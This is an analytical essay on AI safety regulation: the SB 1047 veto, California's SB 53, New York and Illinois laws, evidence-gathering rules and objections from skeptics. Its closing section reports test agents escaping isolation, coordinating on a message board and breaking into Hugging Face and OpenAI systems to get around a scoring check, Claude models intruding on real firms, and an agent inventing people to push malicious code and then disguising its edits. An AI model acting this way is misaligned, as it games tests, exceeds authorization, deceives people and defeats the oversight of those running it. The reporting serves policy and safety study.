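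### Whether safety rules would backfire

Someone could reject both of these objections and still oppose regulation because they expect it to make matters worse. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the danger of an AI takeover is overblown. TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, quotes him calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, since AI will mediate everything people read and watch. In a letter, a16z (2024) predicted that SB 1047 would discourage investment and weaken America's technological lead. In a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Casado and his colleagues say that uncertainty about regulation already discourages open releases, favors rich incumbents over startups and pushes builders toward Chinese open models.

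Other experts share LeCun's worry about concentration. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and asked them to pick the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 percent, and the centralization of power came second, with 23.5 percent. But these experts were ranking an outcome, and they may not share LeCun's view of its cause. The enormous cost of training frontier models favors a few rich companies even without safety rules, so the claim that a law would make this worse needs separate evidence.

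Regulation can favor incumbents because a fixed compliance cost is harder on a small company than on a large one. SB 1047's sponsors tried to avoid this with the $100 million threshold, which left out nearly every startup. Reliable figures for the cost of such rules are scarce. As a hypothetical example, if audits, tests and paperwork came to $5 million per model, they would add 5 percent to the cost of the cheapest covered model and 0.5 percent to the cost of a $1 billion model. The burden would be uneven, but mainly among companies that were already large. Startups might still be hurt indirectly if developers raised prices or released fewer models for them to build on.

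The large developers' behavior only partly fits the theory that they want safety rules in order to keep rivals out. OpenAI's Sam Altman recommended licensing to the Senate in 2023, as a company with that aim might. A year later, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which required no license, while Anthropic gave it qualified support after amendments. The three companies' opposition would be odd if costly safety rules benefited them so much. OpenAI now wants mandatory national rules. A more plausible form of capture is a mild federal law that overrides stricter state laws. The House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preemption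 if the federal standard is too weak.

**China.** The effect on competition with China depends on what the law requires of developers. A one-year pause in training new models could let Chinese developers catch up if they kept training. A duty to report incidents within 72 hours would hardly slow anyone down. Companies couldn't have escaped SB 1047 by moving, because it would have applied to anyone doing business in California. It would have been harder to enforce against a foreign laboratory that posts a model online for anyone to download.

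The gap between open models and the best closed ones therefore matters. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the leaders by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old, but if the gap is still close to that, a law that kept an American model off the market would delay the public's access to similar capabilities by only a few months. This is a strong argument against relying on an American restriction alone, but a weaker one against testing, which would still give officials some warning of what is about to become widely available.

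**Open models.** Lofgren wrote that SB 1047 would require kill switches in AI systems, and that no entrepreneur would build on a system its developer could turn off at any time. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied four days later that the shutdown requirement covered only models in the developer's possession, and the bill's final text supports his reading.

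Lofgren had a better point about liability. The bill required developers to consider what other people might do with a model after release, including with cheaply altered copies. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but nobody can recall an open model, so the same capability might have been lawful to sell as a service and unlawful to publish. Supporters could say the law should make this distinction because the danger differs, but then they have to accept that the bill would have been harder on open developers. Lofgren also cited a July 2024 federal review that advised monitoring open models rather than restricting them at that time.

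### Resilience as an alternative

If restrictions on developers might backfire, governments could put their effort into helping society withstand attacks and accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat AI as a powerful but ordinary general-purpose technology whose effects depend on how quickly people and institutions adopt it. In World Bank slides of the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades, and his policy advice is to "improve resilience, promote diffusion."

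Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the original essay, describes four groups of measures:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society;
- building the technical and policy capabilities that effective defenses need;
- taking steps that would help whatever course AI takes;
- taking steps that make sense if AI stays under human control.

Resilience against hacking could mean repairing software faster and giving defenders early access to good AI tools. Resilience against biological attacks could mean checking orders for synthetic DNA and manufacturing vaccines more quickly. Measures like these work whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or an open model that no one controls. Most would be worth having even if AI never caused a catastrophe, so they also satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor's standard of legitimacy. By contrast, Narayanan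 and Kapoor consider a policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands brittle, because everyone else is unprepared once a model leaks or a rival builds its own.

The plan depends heavily on how much time there is. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, and its forecasters expect a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years. Hospitals and water utilities may not be able to replace their old computer systems that fast. Resilience also means recovering after something goes wrong, which helps little against a permanent loss of control. The fourth group of measures even assumes human control. Governments have neglected even the cheaper parts of this program, and Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why in their later essay.

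Resilience also requires more coercion than its contrast with regulation suggests. Companies that sell synthetic DNA lose money when they turn away customers, so reliable screening probably requires a law. Security standards at utilities probably do too. A legislature that prefers resilience may therefore still impose duties before any catastrophe, but on companies other than AI developers. It could also regulate developers, except where the two approaches conflict. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to spread so that defenders can use it, while advocates of restriction want to keep the most dangerous capabilities from spreading. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organization RAND, avoids part of this dispute by making resilience and risk management core elements of a competitive national strategy.

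### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, are leading critics of the extinction debate. In a 2023 *Scientific American* article, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued that AI already reproduces bias in decisions about people, spreads misinformation and helps make deepfake pornography. They said companies escape responsibility for the systems they sell now if politicians are busy with hypothetical future ones. The editors of *Nature* took a similar position that year in an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

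Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read headlines about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large the impact would be.

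The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment.

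This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes ordinary people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about governments. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, but a committee with two weeks before recess has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, similarly cautions that the experiments leave open whether extinction talk affects official agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

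*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes the causal claim that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then crowd out work on present harms. ChatGPT's success could easily have caused both the investment and the fear. Warnings of extinction also don't seem to worry the public very much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when the messages dealt with nearby harms, such as unemployment and damage to mental health.

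California offers some evidence on whether catastrophic risk distracts legislators from present harms. Lofgren objected that SB 1047 largely ignored demonstrable harms, but Wiener replied that it was one of more than fifty AI bills that session. Others dealt with deepfakes, discrimination and deceptive election advertising. Governor Gavin Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the month before he decided on SB 1047. The bills on present harms did better than the one on catastrophe. That doesn't rule out distraction in Congress. California's legislature usually considers bills one at a time, as Wiener pointed out, while Congress often combines many proposals in one large package, where subjects compete for space.

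### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not ask for proof first. He wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and he thought a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act.

He objected to how the bill chose its targets. Smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, he wrote, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. The bill also applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

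In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI scientists had helped write it. He added that the companies admitted the risks and that nobody could enforce their voluntary commitments. Hinton, who had supported the bill, had called for "legislation with real teeth".

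Newsom's two complaints are compatible, since cost can either understate or overstate danger. But his preferred criterion doesn't work well for the harms the bill covers. A developer finishing a general-purpose model can't know every setting in which people will use it, and someone planning a biological attack won't register as a high-risk user. Testing what the model can do avoids that problem. The bill required such testing and used cost only to decide who had to do it. To address his first complaint, Newsom could have asked for a way to add dangerous smaller models. Wiener's reply on evidence was no better. He pointed to the eminent scientists who helped write the bill, but their involvement is only some evidence of its quality, not the empirical analysis Newsom asked for.

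Lofgren welcomed the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and said the federal government should handle the matter. Congress has yet to do so, but in 2025 Newsom signed California's next attempt, SB 53, which took a lighter approach. A California Assembly analysis describes the bill as focusing on transparency. It required developers to publish a safety protocol and explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but prescribed no particular standard for managing them.

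### Republican objections in late 2026

Trump's opposition is broader than Newsom's. In September 2026 he called the idea that AI threatens humanity a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also claimed that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". This resembles a16z's argument about existing law, and has the same difficulty with agents that commit crimes nobody told them to commit. By November, TVW was reporting that he emphasized the race with China and preferred voluntary screening of new models to a mandate. Even voluntary government screening is hard to justify if the danger is a hoax. Obernolte, who leads the House's AI task force, reads Trump more charitably, as attacking excessive regulation rather than all oversight.

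Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also thinks the industry's warnings are overstated. Roll Call quotes him saying that companies "can self-regulate" and should slow down if they want to, but that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. His objection is reasonable against a moratorium, but it doesn't apply to most of the bills before Congress, which would let development continue.

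Other House Republicans suspect the companies' motives. Prior (2026), in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*, quotes Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist, who sees a "false sense of urgency". Downing asks why executives who fear their technology don't stop developing it themselves. Brad Knott of North Carolina compares the executives to established companies that use big government to suppress competition. Knott may be right about some proposals, but his suspicion is little help in judging whether a particular rule would exclude competitors. Competition answers Downing's question, since executives who want all companies to slow down at once have a reason to go to the government.

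Several Republicans share some of these doubts without rejecting legislation. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who disagreed with the word "hoax", wants the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law. Obernolte wants Congress to act soon, before what he called a "Chernobyl moment". In *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Kriti Upadhyaya (2026) argues that economic and military incentives make it impossible to stop AI but that governments can still steer it.

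Two more Republicans doubt that Congress knows enough. Ralph Norman of South Carolina said of AI that "it's too complex a subject", and Jimmy Patronis of Florida thinks Congress lacks the expertise to tell a new industry how to proceed. Patronis also said that AI "needs a kill switch", but a law requiring one would have to define it. Lack of expertise is a good reason for Congress not to write detailed engineering requirements, but it doesn't justify asking for no information, because Congress can require AI companies to disclose what they know without understanding the technology itself.

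## The case for laws that gather evidence first

A legislator who thinks Congress knows too little about AI to regulate it could still vote for a law that would help it learn more. This position attracts people on both sides of the argument about catastrophe, because they face the same problem. Acting early, on thin evidence, may impose burdens that turn out to be useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, or make it too late to act, if AI's capabilities improve suddenly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma", a term it takes from an international scientific report that Yoshua Bengio led.

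The dilemma is hardest for a government that thinks it must either impose a ban or do nothing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tries to avoid it by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, and *process* regulation limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. For AI, a ban on releasing a model would be substantive, while a duty to register it, test it, keep records or report accidents would be process regulation. Such duties are *evidence-seeking rules* when they give regulators information they would otherwise lack.

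Casper and his co-authors, who are computer scientists, accept that scientific ignorance can be a good, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. The distinction between the two kinds of rule isn't perfectly sharp, because a rule that requires a company to test a model for three months before release also delays the release.

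### What waiting would miss

The main argument for evidence-gathering laws is that the existing evidence is skewed, so a government that simply waits for more of it will overlook some dangers. The evidence is skewed partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it.

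Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult a demographic group, but the model may still describe its members in subtly different language. Even safety tests can mislead, as in a study that Casper and colleagues cite, where many tests of harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability.

The most serious gap concerns disasters without precedent. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. The example supports disclosure even better than they suggest. Engineers had found damage to the booster seals after earlier shuttle flights, and the night before the launch some of them advised against it, but the officials who made the final decision did not know about that advice.

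The companies that regulation would affect also do much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta each ranked among the top 20 organizations by number of papers at NeurIPS 2023, one of the field's largest conferences.

All these biases would hide danger, and Casper and colleagues say little about biases that would exaggerate it. A safety researcher gets more attention for reporting that a model misbehaved than for reporting that it behaved well, and a company can advertise a product's power by calling it dangerous. The omission does little to weaken the case for process rules, because standard, mandatory reports would help correct bias in either direction.

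### The comparison with tobacco

Industries have often called for more evidence to put off regulation. Casper and colleagues present three similar passages. One is from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third is from a 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047. Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who had helped the company play down the dangers of smoking and later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

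The resemblance doesn't show that Lofgren was wrong. By 1965 researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer in large studies of smokers, and the surgeon general had said so publicly the year before. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so a person can sincerely ask for more evidence. The comparison is more useful as an argument for disclosure. Tobacco and oil companies knew things about their products that the public did not, and a law that made them share their research might have shortened the argument by years.

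Companies also have a reason not to write down the dangers they know about. Casper and colleagues cite standard legal advice that warns engineers against describing a product's dangers in an email, because an opposing lawyer may one day show it to a jury. They point to *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 decision about the Ford Pinto, as a case in which a company's internal communications about risk hurt it in court. If every developer had to document dangers, companies would lose much of the advantage of staying silent. Courts could also compare a developer's records with its competitors', so a company with unusually careless practices would have more to fear from a lawsuit.

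### What governments could ask for

Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives, which they intend to be useful whichever AI danger turns out to matter. Governments could require developers of frontier systems to do the following, among other things:

- register each system, even if they never release it;
- assess its risks, and have an independent outsider assess them too;
- monitor how people use it after release;
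- document whether they have a procedure for shutting it down;
- report substantial incidents promptly.

In February 2025 they compared seven jurisdictions with the list. The European Union, which had passed its AI Act the year before, met nine of the objectives in full and five in part. China and South Korea each met three in full. The United States and Britain each met only one, by having a government institute that studied AI risks. None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments, and none had given courts the power to compare developers' documentation.

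These scores are a rough guide at best. They weight all objectives equally and do not measure enforcement, so a government could score well by passing laws it never applies. The American score also left out the states, which have since passed most of the country's laws on the subject.

### How far the two camps disagree

Casper and colleagues aimed some of their criticism at *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), an essay by seventeen academics, some with industry ties that the essay did not disclose. It appeared five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because otherwise a major law might do more harm than good.

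That test is demanding for a ban, but the essay still supports other measures. Bommasani and colleagues thought transparency requirements would help people analyze risks, and they suggested a registry of capable models. They also wanted an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. They proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible developments, such as a particular dangerous capability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a capability will appear could still agree on what to do if it did.

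Casper and colleagues called the essay's milestones "unworkably vague", which was partly fair. The first milestone was a taxonomy of AI risks, and researchers had already published a large one. The essay also did not specify which disclosures the law should require. By July 2025, however, all of its seventeen authors and three new colleagues were recommending that policymakers require major AI companies to tell governments and the public more about their safety practices. They also wanted legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, and acknowledged that tobacco companies had exploited inconclusive studies.

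The three new colleagues had just helped to write the California report, which Newsom commissioned in September 2024. Bommasani and colleagues took no position in it on any bill, but they rejected the idea that evidence-based policy must wait for observed harm. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. Nuclear weapons are an easier case than AI, because physicists could make that prediction from well-tested theory, while AI researchers have no comparable theory of what the next model will do. The report describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature, so it recommends ways to learn more, including outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm after release.

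By mid-2025 the two camps agreed on most of what a legislature could pass soon, and Casper and Bommasani had contributed to the same international report on the evidence dilemma. They still differed over how precise a law needs to be. According to the 2024 essay, no solid evidence supported the computation thresholds in existing policies. Casper and colleagues replied that a poor threshold in a process rule would only make some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is a good answer for a registration form but a weaker one for an annual audit, which takes more work.

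### The state laws

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) cites the California report for its "sound principles". The law covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and puts most of the burden on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

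These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also summarize their risk assessments. They send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries about the models they use internally, usually every three months. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control.

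The duty to report incidents is narrow. For most kinds of "critical safety incident", the law requires a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. A break-in by an AI agent, like those this summer, would apparently not count if nobody was hurt and the agent had not deceived its developer. This is a serious omission in a law meant to gather evidence, because officials can learn a great deal from near misses.

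New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect the same day. It largely follows the California and New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but adds an annual independent audit for large developers. Neither California nor New York requires one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, said the bill "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". But auditors will check only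 whether a developer complies with the law's framework requirements, so a company with a lax framework might still pass.

California's SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel for worried employees, with monthly updates to the person who complained, though Davis Wright Tremaine also credits Illinois with going beyond California by requiring such a channel. New York has no whistleblower provisions.

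The table compares the three laws with the FRONTIER Act, Jay Obernolte's House bill. The Illinois deadlines and penalties come from Carahsoft, a technology vendor that sells to governments. The New York ones come from the announcement Governor Kathy Hochul's office made when she signed the law in December 2025.

| Measure | Who must comply | Main duties | Penalty or sanction | Takes effect | Effect on other law |
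|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk summaries; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | Overrides local rules adopted since 1 January 2025; gives way where federal law preempts it |
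| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | 1 January 2027 | Congress could preempt it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with audits only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger; undergo yearly audits | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Congress could preempt it |
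| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Report incidents; undergo independent audits; keep assessing safety | Emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model | Not law | Obernolte favors a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development |

In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the penalties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, although California employees can sue a company that retaliates against them. The fines are small. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. A company may comply anyway to protect its reputation, but one that expects a disclosure to cost it billions would lose less by paying the fine.

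### What Congress might add

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026, and it had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. Besides setting process rules, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the developer's activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no such power.

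If Congress preempted the state laws but passed weaker reporting duties, officials would learn less than they do now. SB 53 offers a way to avoid duplicate paperwork without preemption. It allows California to let developers report incidents under a federal rule instead, provided the rule is at least about as strict.

Two House Democrats from California have plans that go well beyond gathering evidence. Ro Khanna would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails are in place, with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards. Ted Lieu's bill would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. It would also let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents, though by then it might be too late. Casper and colleagues ask only that developers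 document whether they have a shutdown procedure. From that, Congress could at least learn how much Lieu's requirement would change.

Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would do more to fill the gap in SB 53. It would require developers to report dangerous cyber capabilities, failures of critical safeguards and loss of control over autonomous agents. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and enters the House in January, wants independently verified safety standards with fines for violations.

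### Duties that start with a capability

A legislature can also agree on a strict duty in advance and let later evidence determine when it takes effect, as Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors proposed. Bommasani and colleagues' "blueprint" relies on the same idea, and developers already use it in their own safety policies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, which all set stronger safeguards for more dangerous models.

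Anthropic's third level, ASL-3, shows how this works. In early 2025 the company required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, it reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need them. In May it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them, so it released the model with the safeguards, including filters for weapons-related requests and better security against theft.

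Anthropic acted without establishing that the model had the dangerous capability. This is a sensible way to handle the evidence dilemma when the precaution is fairly light. If the policy had required proof, the company could have released the model without the safeguards while its testers argued about the results. This approach would be harder to defend if the company had to destroy the model because it couldn't rule out a danger.

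A statute could specify which capability triggers a duty, how to test for that capability and what the duty is. SB 53 largely leaves these choices to developers. They must follow their own frameworks but can rewrite them if they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. SB 53 does not forbid such a change. A company would find it harder to change a threshold set in law as its models approached it, but the government would need people who could judge the tests.

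Mengesha warns that badly set triggers can raise false alarms, which create pressure to relax the rules, or miss real dangers, which lets harm build up. Existing triggers also handle each type of danger separately and give no clear instructions for, say, a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot make itself more capable. Mengesha would have developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file "if-then" plans in a registry before a crisis. Some could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers. Nobody has yet tried this for AI, and companies would probably resist it, since a vague plan leaves them more freedom.

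### Objections from both sides

People who want immediate binding limits object that disclosure does not stop a dangerous system. Under SB 53, a developer could report a serious risk and release the model anyway, provided its framework allowed that. The public might also hear little about an accident, because the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests and the state will begin publishing anonymized annual summaries only in 2027. Disclosure can still lead to lawsuits, resignations or new laws, but these take time. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that humanity would not survive the first failure has good reason to find this inadequate. But most legislators are not yet convinced, and better information is one of the few things that might convince them or show that they were right to doubt it.

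A reporting law needs only the modest premise that catastrophe is plausible enough to be worth checking. Skeptics object that even a reporting duty rests on an unproved premise, and California's legislature built SB 53 around catastrophic risk, which it took more seriously than some of them do. Casper and colleagues don't help their case by calling the burden of misdirected paperwork negligible compared with AI's "societal-scale risks", since skeptics dispute the size of those risks. But the legislature found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, which limits the extra work. Casado wants research on marginal risk, and that research would need some of the information that such laws produce.

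Skeptics have a better argument when they worry that reporting duties will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers. That is reassuring only if evidence of low risk can also persuade them to relax the rules. California's SB 53 has no expiry date. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the definitions of covered models and developers, but it doesn't have to advise on whether the reports justify keeping the duties. Legislators who say they are gathering evidence could at least state in the law what findings would lead them to repeal it.

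## How far recent incidents and tests bear on the larger risk

Critics of binding law often call the danger from AI speculative, but that description now fits only part of it. The fear that AI will permanently escape human control combines five claims:

1. AI systems act outside their instructions.
2. They do so with serious capability.
3. They resist correction.
4. Better systems are worse in this respect.
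5. The result is a catastrophe.

In 2026 two developers and a British government institute described cases of the first two in detail. The evidence on the third and fourth is partial and conflicting, and the fifth is still entirely an inference.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve data called a flag. OpenAI meant to seal the agents off from the internet and from each other. It ran them without the filters it applies to customers' use, to measure the models' full abilities.

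Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave each other messages in a service that supplied them with software, and then to reach the internet through it. Of the tasks they discussed in those messages, 93 percent were among the 198.

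Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack and divided up the work. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores, because the results might help the others. OpenAI found that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

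The agents did all this for a test score. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags. But they had also read that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how to get around that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

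Agents like these write out their reasoning as they work, and investigators who write that an agent believed something are describing that text. In July Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents may not have considered what they did cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The reasoning published in August makes Fortune's suggestion hard to accept. Agents repeatedly wrote that the attack was outside their task or unauthorized, and then carried on. One paused until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 percent quickly joined in.

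OpenAI traces the behavior partly to training, which had rewarded similar shortcuts. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a specified timestamp but had no tool for setting the time. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

The outside investigation had serious limits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could redact what they published. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Agents running that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule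 out that it misled them. Representative Greg Casar complained in a public letter that giving "hand-picked investigators" a few supervised days was no substitute for public release. The basic facts don't depend on the investigation, though, because Hugging Face caught the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible.

### Other break-ins

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the test environment, the models did have access, and they treated the real companies they found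 as part of the exercise. They got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In the worst case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. In most of those runs, Claude may never have come across a real target, so this figure doesn't measure how often it misbehaves when it gets the chance.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access in its own tests and asked them to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models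 took none in 44 runs combined.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example yet of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions to. AISI still doesn't know how far the agent's reasoning treated the situation as fiction.

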